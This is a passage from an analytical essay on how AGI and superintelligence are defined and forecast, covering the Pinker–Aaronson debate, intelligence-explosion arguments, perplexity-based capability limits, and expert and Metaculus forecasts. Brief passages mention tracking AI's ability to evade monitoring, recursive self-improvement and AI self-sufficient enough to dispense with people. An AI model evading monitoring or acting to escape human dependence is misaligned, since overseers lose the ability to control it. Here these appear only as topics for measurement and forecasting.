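Superintelligence is clearer than AGI in the extreme case, where a machine is far better than everyone at everything. Once a forecaster allows exceptions, someone has to decide how much each domain matters, which is the same problem that makes human-level AI hard to define.

### Pinker and Aaronson on whether the idea is coherent

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the trouble is worse than a few unclear phrases. In 2022 he debated the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange on his blog as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*

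Pinker accepts that people have a general factor of intelligence but considers it irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines may tend to have better sound systems, but this correlation doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle". Some IQ tests include recalling strings of digits, which programs of the 1970s could do far better than any person, but this didn't help them cure cancer. Pinker thinks that people who talk about superintelligence combine many different mechanisms into one imaginary quantity, then extrapolate it with a "comic-book prefix".

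His main analogy is with Superman. Anyone can define "superpower" by listing abilities such as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognize someone who had all of them. But no single kind of body produces them all. Steroids make people faster and stronger, but a larger dose won't make them fly. Engineers had to develop separate technologies to build machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays.

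Aaronson replies that this argument mixes two complaints. He calls a concept coherent if people could recognize an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, though physically impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. Since Pinker admits that people would recognize a superintelligence, their disagreement must be about whether one could exist.

Aaronson explains "superintelligence" by a comparison with John von Neumann, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for his brilliance in many fields. A superintelligence would exceed von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Aaronson also describes a future in which devices can do "everything important that we can do, much better than we can". He doesn't claim to have necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but he sees no reason to think that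 human brains are near the physical limit of intelligence, since the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted their size, and evolution didn't select them for algebraic number theory.

Pinker objected that recognition is a subjective test and concerns something nobody has seen. He added that "everything" covers a great deal of work. Driving has a simple goal and only three kinds of control, yet it had taken far longer to automate than he expected. Other inventions are never built because they are difficult and not very useful, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted decades ago. Aaronson responded with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could ever play music, order food, send messages and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would be wrong to conclude from the difficulty of each task that the device makes no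 sense.

The Superman and computer analogies lead to different predictions. If each ability needs its own technology, AI will surpass people in one field at a time, at considerable expense. If one technology serves many purposes, AI could surpass people in many fields at around the same time. Driverless cars still fit Pinker's view fairly well, because their software does little besides drive. But he also thought that the methods behind the successes of 2022 were useless for many of the remaining challenges, and language models built with closely related methods have since proved famous theorems and rewritten large programs. For desk work, the computer now looks like the better analogy.

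Aaronson's comparison with von Neumann would be easiest to apply in mathematics, where a proof can be very hard to find but much easier to check, so ordinary mathematicians could confirm that a system was better than they were. It would be harder to apply to wisdom, because a person who lacks it may not recognize good advice until years later, if at all. The word "important" in Aaronson's other description, like "domains of interest" in Bostrom's, leaves the reader to decide what counts.

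### An explosion without a general measure

Chalmers had already tried to show that forecasts of runaway progress don't require intelligence to be a single quantity, an idea Pinker rejects. He replaces intelligence with G, a capacity that helps a system build successors with more G, and H, a capacity people care about that rises with G.

G and H don't have to rise at the same rate. Chalmers considers a case in which H becomes 100 times greater only when G becomes 1,000 times greater. If each generation improves G by 10%, H takes about 73 generations to become 100 times greater, compared with 49 if G and H rise together. The link between them also only has to hold in some type of machine that people can build.

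The argument works if G improves the ability to build systems with H, even if G doesn't improve H directly. A better programmer, for example, isn't necessarily happier but may be better at creating happy systems.

This makes the forecast of an explosion more defensible, but the forecast is then of something less than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If only a few of the capacities people care about rose with G, the system would be far beyond humans in just those areas. This suggests that a forecaster who accepts the argument should predict particular abilities, such as programming far better than any person.

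### Thorstad's objection to the forecast

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI might approach the human level. He rejects the forecast of an intelligence explosion because he thinks intelligence probably won't grow fast enough for long enough.

How long intelligence would take to increase a thousandfold depends heavily on its growth rate. Thorstad calculates that it would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

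Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If engineers eliminate nine tenths of a program's running time, the remaining tenth still limits it to ten times its old speed. Chips and power stations take time to build, and physical laws limit how small a transistor can be.

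Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that the thesis could fail. If the first generation improved by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, intelligence could keep increasing forever without ever rising more than about 21% above its starting level.

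Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in their design abilities led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the early days of computing can't show that such returns will last, because the easy discoveries were still available then. The example also treats design ability as intelligence, but some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

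Another of Thorstad's arguments depends on how we measure progress. Thorstad argues that in chess, Go, weather prediction and other areas, exponential increases in computing power have led at best to linear improvements in performance. But every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had produced a plausible measure of intelligence with consistent exponential growth. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, known as their time horizon, has since grown exponentially, although a few years of such growth don't show that it will continue through a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

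The argument about growth does need a clearer concept, because a forecast of explosive growth requires meaningful units. Thorstad makes a similar point about hardware. Leading chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but anyone who concludes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent should explain what that means.

Even if Thorstad is right about growth, AI could become superintelligent slowly, through ordinary research. His argument is a reason to doubt that it will happen within months of AI reaching human level.

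### What a superintelligence could achieve

People often forecast superintelligence because they expect it to bring benefits such as curing diseases or stopping climate change. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) questions whether those benefits would follow. It argues, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, that intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI system could excel on some of them and still lack what a particular problem requires.

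According to the paper, a system with the greatest possible intelligence in every respect might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing time that its answer to climate change, for example, would come too late. A more limited system would be easier to build, the paper adds, but its designers might leave out the ability needed to solve a given problem.

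Bostrom's definition falls between these two cases. It requires a system to greatly exceed human intelligence, but not to reach the greatest intelligence possible, so the difficulty of building a perfect system doesn't show that superintelligence is far away. The paper also expresses doubt that fluent language would lead to scientific creativity, but the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are evidence against this in at least one science.

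Its point about cooperation is harder to answer. Climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A superintelligence might find a brilliant plan that they refuse to follow, or there might be no plan that everyone could accept. So even a forecaster who knew that a system was superintelligent would need to predict what people would let it do before predicting that it would end poverty.

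### Whether the target is still far away

Toner thinks "AGI" has outlived its usefulness but still recommends "superintelligence" to people who want to say that AI has a long way to go, because today's systems are still different enough from a superintelligence for the word to indicate a direction. This is not an estimate of how many years it will take to build one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, by contrast, expect AI to keep a mix of strengths and weaknesses, so they doubt it will outperform people at virtually everything.

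These views can both be right for now, because "superintelligence" can indicate the direction AI is heading even if AI never gets there. They conflict when someone predicts a date for superintelligence. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, AI will satisfy loose definitions of it while failing strict ones, and people will argue about it much as they now argue about AGI. Toner's reasoning leads to the same warning, because a term that is useful only while superintelligence is far off will stop being useful as AI gets closer to it. A commenter on Toner's post thought misleading definitions were already appearing.

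Whether people would call an AI superintelligent depends on what humans still do better. Almost everyone would still call it superintelligent if it were worse than humans only at a few party games, but many would not if it were worse at learning a new job or noticing its own mistakes.

The AI analyst Ajeya Cotra, whom Toner quotes, points out that phrases like "virtually all" lose people's attention and are easy to interpret in very different ways. A vague direction may be enough to tell the public that AI will improve a great deal, but a law or an agreement between companies needs something measurable.

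### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Such limits would require a way to compare AI's capabilities with people's. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

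Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should track perplexity, a measure of how well their models predict text. His reason is that the abilities of modern AI come mainly from pretraining, which means training a model to predict a very large amount of text.

Suppose a model gives the next three fragments of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if each fragment had been one of four equally likely options. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower numbers are better.

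OpenAI tests its models on private code excluded from their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the latest of the three models. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50%.

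Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. He didn't say where the first limit should be, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Perplexity is much easier to measure than superintelligence, but it doesn't compare AI with people. A loss of 0.76 can't usefully be called above or below human level, because people don't do mathematics or run companies by predicting fragments of code. Only after building a model with this loss could OpenAI observe that it solved open problems. So perplexity can help enforce a limit people have already chosen, but they need other evidence to determine where AI becomes dangerous or far exceeds human ability.

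Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can help predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect improvements from the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. The table shows Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability index is Anthropic's own, and higher scores are better.

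| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Judging models by loss alone would hide or reverse some of the differences in capability shown by the index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

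Kaplan also objects that developers can change the loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test, which makes a limit easy to game. He adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company tests on its own code, so one company's 0.8 may not be equivalent to another's.

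It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading private models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it is, especially since a limit would push companies to improve their models in other ways.

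Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and Kaplan also wants more than one. According to oaoage, he proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is close to Chalmers's G, since it measures how much AI helps create better AI. Companies could set a limit on it without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

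## What happens when forecasters fix a definition

Forecasters can avoid some confusion by defining AGI before they forecast it, and several groups have done so since 2016. Their results suggest that small differences in wording can move the expected date by decades. A precise question can also be about something other than what people wanted to know.

### Every task and every occupation

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports their answers to two similar questions. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better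 and more cheaply.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap between the 2023 medians is hard to justify, because occupations largely consist of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does better than a surgeon, it is unclear why they would need another seven decades to do the job. AI Impacts gave many of its questions to random subsets of respondents, so the gap probably doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers also put full automation of labour many decades after high-level machine intelligence, at 122 years away.

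Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have assumed that employers had to adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

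The format of the question also affected forecasts when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

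Some of the survey's answers are inconsistent. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050. That is three years after their date for machines that do every task better than people, even though mathematics is one of those tasks. In September 2026, about three years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. The survey is still good evidence of how wording affects forecasts, but its dates are now mainly of historical interest.

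Other surveys have varied the share of work that machines must be able to do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do different shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI had an even chance of being able to do 90% of them in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Defining AGI by the 99% threshold instead of the 90% one would therefore make the median forecast 25 years later.

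A more recent panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, also uses a demanding definition. Its members are AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. In spring 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050.

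### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people publish forecasts and later find out how accurate they were. Two of its questions about AGI have been open since 2020. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistook for people
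- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system that can:

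- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound as well as text, with judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, using a suitable robot
- average at least 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt

Both lists come much closer to passing the clarity test than the word "AGI" does. The table shows how the median forecasts changed.

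| Source and date | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Metaculus, late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
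| Metaculus, November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The two medians were more than five years apart in October 2025 and about three years apart a year later, though a journalist could report either as the date for AGI. Forecasters were also very uncertain about each date. When the median for general AI was November 2030, the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

LEAP's median forecast was 2050, about 17 years later than the Metaculus median for general AI from around the same time, even though LEAP excluded physical work and Metaculus required a robot. LEAP's definition is harder to meet in other ways, because most jobs involve more than answering exam questions like those in the Metaculus definition. But the two groups also had different forecasters, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the definitions. A fairer comparison would randomly assign the two definitions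 within one group, as AI Impacts did with tasks and occupations.

### Resolving too early or too late

A precisely defined question can stay open because of a condition that hardly anyone cares about. Suppose a company builds a system that can do the work of most scientists. The weakly general question will stay open until somebody also has the system play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the company may see no reason to do that. The question also limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data. Developers train leading models on a large part of the internet, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. A model could therefore be disqualified because of its training data even if it could prove a famous theorem.

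The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was once October 18, 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market on whether that forecast would come true. One trader bet against it because the criteria included playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and required a single system to meet them all. The Metaculus question was still open in the second half of 2026.

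The robot requirement in the harder question is easier to defend, because many people think general intelligence includes skill with physical objects. But the model car task is irrelevant to readers who want to know when AI will replace office workers, and the median date doesn't show how much of the expected wait is due to that task.

A question can also resolve before the event people had in mind has happened. A developer could take an existing chatbot and train it specifically on Winograd schemas, school mathematics and one Atari game. If the resulting single model could do all of these and describe what it was doing, it might meet the criteria for weakly general AI without being any better at other work. The criteria were chosen as signs of broad ability, but developers can train a system to meet each one separately.

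The harder question may have the same weakness. Traders in a very small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it does at 76%. The market's creator will settle it by deciding whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so traders are again forecasting how someone will use the word.

An early resolution would matter because Metaculus also has questions about what will follow AGI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was that 39.7% of the US population covered by the employment statistics would have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. The median forecast for annual world economic growth was 7.4%. Only 28 people had answered the employment question and 35 the growth question.

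A system that could only pass exams and assemble a model car wouldn't put a third of American workers out of a job, so the forecasters must expect a system that meets the published criteria to be able to do far more. This is a claim about projectibility, that the tested abilities predict untested ones, and it needs its own evidence.

### What recent forecasts define

Well-known people in AI made several confident forecasts in 2026, but not all about the same thing. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses this term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. "Full AGI", in his terms, could also match the most exceptional achievements of human minds.

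DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and suggests an "Einstein Test" for it. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

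This is a much higher standard than Legg's, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed it. Both forecasts could come true if minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and a system capable of making Einstein's discovery arrived in 2029. A headline that DeepMind's founders expect AGI within three years would be accurate, but it would leave out that they define AGI differently.

The Einstein Test has practical problems too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a model might fail because it had too little data rather than because it lacked creativity. A success would be suspect if even a few later physics papers were included in the training data by mistake. Running the test also costs money, and a forecaster who relied on it would want to know what happens to the forecast if nobody runs it.

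The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have a bet about how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus referred to the tasks when he responded to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

Some of the tasks are fairly easy to check, such as turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify, or writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Others include following the plot of a new film and learning almost any new video game within hours. Three of the tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. The other seven tasks aren't enough to reach the threshold of eight, so somebody will have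 to judge whether at least one piece of AI work deserves comparison with a prizewinner.

The bet is still a better forecast than one with no criteria. The *State of AI Report*, published each year by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its nine predictions in October 2026 with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition, as Lee points out. Benaich grades the predictions a year later, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't help him grade "AGI 2027", which has no conditions.

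| Forecaster | What they predict | When | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do what people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 | No agreed list of tasks |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years | Perhaps the Einstein Test |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten listed tasks | They bet on the end of 2027 | Judge each task |
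| Benaich | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | Nothing stated |
| LEAP panel | Better than top experts at 90% of non-physical work, at limited cost | Median 2050 | Compare AI with experts, task by task |

Benaich's and LEAP's forecasts are the furthest apart in the table. They might reflect opposite views of AI progress, or Benaich might accept LEAP's date for LEAP's definition. We can't tell which without his definition.

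### One forecaster, three headlines

An invented example shows how much can depend on a missing definition. A forecaster has settled views about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

| Definition of AGI | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Matches a typical adult at most cognitive tasks | 85% |
| Also does 90% of desk jobs without supervision, at no more than the human cost | 40% |
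| Also does every other paid job, including physical ones | 10% |

A journalist could truthfully report that this forecaster gives AGI by 2030 an 85%, 40% or 10% chance, depending on the definition. If the headline says 40%, readers who picture robots doing every job will overestimate the forecaster's confidence fourfold, because the forecaster gives that only a 10% chance. Readers who think of AGI as roughly a typical adult will conclude that it probably won't arrive by 2030, although the forecaster gives it an 85% chance.

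Comparisons between forecasters go wrong in the same way. If another forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and means AI that does every paid job, they think such AI is three times as likely by then as the forecaster in the 40% headline does, but they will sound more cautious.

The example also shows how little an announcement that AGI has arrived should change the forecast. Suppose everyone agrees in 2028 that AI matches a typical adult at most cognitive tasks. If the forecaster learns nothing else, the chance for desk jobs rises from 40% to 47% (40 divided by 85), and the chance for every job rises from 10% to 12%. The changes are small because the forecaster had already given this milestone an 85% chance. The label "AGI" alone is therefore little reason to think that all work is about to disappear.

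Publishing all three numbers would take one more sentence than publishing one, and it would expose some mistakes. Each definition in the table includes the requirements of the one before it, so the probability cannot rise from one row to the next. The AI Impacts results had a similar inconsistency, because the forecast date for AI doing all tasks was earlier than the date for one very hard task.

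### Whether changing forecasts are still informative

Defenders of these surveys and questions can reply that an imperfect measure may still show change. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still shows whether someone is losing weight, as long as the error stays the same.

The AI Impacts surveys support this reply. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Respondents gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence under both question formats than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues had added researchers from four more conferences and journals but found no notable effect on opinion. So AI researchers did come to expect faster progress under both definitions. Their forecasts for individual tasks moved less uniformly. Of the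 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was only one year.

Metaculus gives a more complicated picture, partly because a median date tends to move later as time passes. If forecasters always thought that AGI, having not yet arrived, had a 20% chance of arriving in the next year, their median would always be about three years away. It would move a year later every year, even though they had learned nothing that made them more pessimistic.

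The median for general AI was almost the same in November 2026 as in February 2025, although 21 months had passed. On this simple model, forecasters had become more optimistic overall. But the median slipped by 34 months in the first 16 months, much more than waiting alone would explain, and then moved earlier. The median for weakly general AI also moved later until June 2026 and then earlier. The two medians moved in the same direction for most of this period, which supports the reply.

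However, the forecasters may have agreed on the wrong direction for a while. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that most people had expected AI to advance too slowly. For much of that time, the Metaculus medians were moving later. The forecasters may have been paying more attention to the robot and the Atari game, or may have misjudged the technology. The group also changed, growing from about 1,500 people forecasting general AI in February 2025 to 1,900 in late 2026.

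Changes in AGI forecasts are reasonable evidence of changing opinion, especially when forecasts on several differently worded questions shift together, but they are weaker evidence of progress in AI. Todd could compare forecasts with results because the outcomes were known by October 2026. Forecasts of specific indicators can be checked this way every few months, while the AGI questions remain unresolved after six years.

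### Who is an expert on AI that doesn't exist yet

Surveys of AI experts are based on the assumption that expertise in AI helps people forecast AGI. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses, but note that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may know little about the economic and political influences on technology.

Forecasts also depend on which experts answer. An influential survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 had 170 respondents. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited people in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The largest group, 72 people who had attended a conference on AGI, was also the keenest to answer. People who choose to work on AGI may know more about it than other researchers do, but they are also more likely to have entered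 the field because they thought it was achievable. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, and were more certain about them, than people at two general AI conferences.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that even a detailed understanding of today's AI can't establish what AGI will be like, because AGI is still hypothetical. They also argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society mostly come from disagreements about other questions, such as whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technological progress tends to speed up or level off. Being good at training neural networks doesn't settle any of these. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament,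 and joked that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini therefore want to broaden who counts as an expert.

They are right that technical knowledge isn't enough, but other kinds of knowledge have a mixed record too. One of their own examples is the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he noticed that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general law of accelerating progress. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

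Recent results suggest that technical knowledge helps over short periods. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Events that company leaders predicted within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months. These leaders know about unreleased systems, which is a large advantage when forecasting the next year but probably a small one for 2050. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress would also make anyone who tends to be optimistic look more accurate.

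The definition partly determines which experts forecasters should ask. The people who train models are the obvious choice if AGI means a high score on a set of tests, but if it means AI that can do every occupation, forecasters also need to know what electricians, nurses and managers do. When AI Impacts asked researchers to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to master, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of healthcare with 56 and management with 49. Within three years, AI had proved famous theorems and rewritten large programs. It hasn't completely taken over those occupations, so the respondents could still be right. But they may have known the difficulties of their own work best and underestimated the difficulties of other people's.

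AI systems may soon join human experts in forecasting AGI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers are still finding out how well this skill carries over to conditional forecasts, such as those about life after AGI. Even a more skilful forecaster will need to know which definition of AGI a question uses.

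## Concepts proposed in place of AGI

Several people who find "AGI" too unclear have proposed alternatives. Some alternatives name a more specific ability or an effect on the world, and others replace the single threshold with a scale or a list. Forecasts that use these alternatives still need resolvability, projectibility and decision relevance, and some objections to "AGI" also apply to the alternatives.

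### Naming the change that matters

People who say that everything will be different "once we have AGI" should instead name the milestone they expect to cause the change, according to Toner, and explain why it would. Toner gives four examples:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as people, which could lead to massive, irrecoverable job losses
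- self-sufficient AI, which wouldn't need people for energy, chips or anything else, and so could dispense with them
- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should radically change how people treat it

A company would probably know whether it still needed human researchers, so full automation of research has a fairly clear boundary. But the effects of automation could start much earlier, since automating nine tenths of the research could make it up to ten times as fast.

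AI progress has probably begun to accelerate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A government that waited for full automation before acting might therefore miss much of the change it wanted to prepare for.

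Outsiders can't easily check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

Forecasters also need a unit for the speed of AI progress. In a pilot study of forecasts about faster AI research, METR (2025) rejected perplexity, a common performance measure in earlier research, because it misses improvements from later stages of training, such as those that produce reasoning models. METR instead asked forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the relative economic value of different models. This measure covers more of what matters, but it relies on judgement, which the clarity test is meant to avoid.

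Adaptability matters to a labour ministry because workers who lose one job usually look for another, and AI that learned as quickly as they did could take that one too. Goldfeder and colleagues also emphasize learning in their replacement for AGI, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". But forecasters would have to specify which jobs the AI must learn, which people it must keep up with, and how much help it can have. ARC Prize didn't conclude that Astra was an AGI even though it needed fewer moves than people to master the ARC-AGI-3 games.

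Self-sufficiency supports stronger inferences about what else AI could do, because AI that could run mines, power stations and chip factories without help would need capable robots as well as software. But nobody can be sure AI would manage without people while people still work in those places. A forecaster could instead predict smaller steps, such as the first chip factory to run for a year with no human staff. These would also be more useful as warnings, since by the time AI was fully self-sufficient, it might be too late for people to respond.

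Whether an AI system has moral status is harder to check than whether it is AGI. Scientists still disagree about which animals are conscious, and an AI system could become conscious without anyone noticing. A forecaster can predict when a country will pass a law to protect AI systems, but that is a forecast of people's opinions about moral status, and those opinions could be wrong in either direction.

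### Forecasting effects instead of abilities

Another approach is to forecast AI's effects instead of its capabilities. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters using this definition don't have to decide whether a system is generally intelligent, since a collection of narrow systems could be transformative and an AGI that hardly anyone used would not be.

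Forecasters who predict AI's effect directly don't have to infer it from test scores, but people may not recognize the effect until long after it has begun. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet American factories didn't see a surge in productivity from electric power until the 1920s. In 1900, a person could reasonably have said either that electricity had transformed the economy or that it hadn't.

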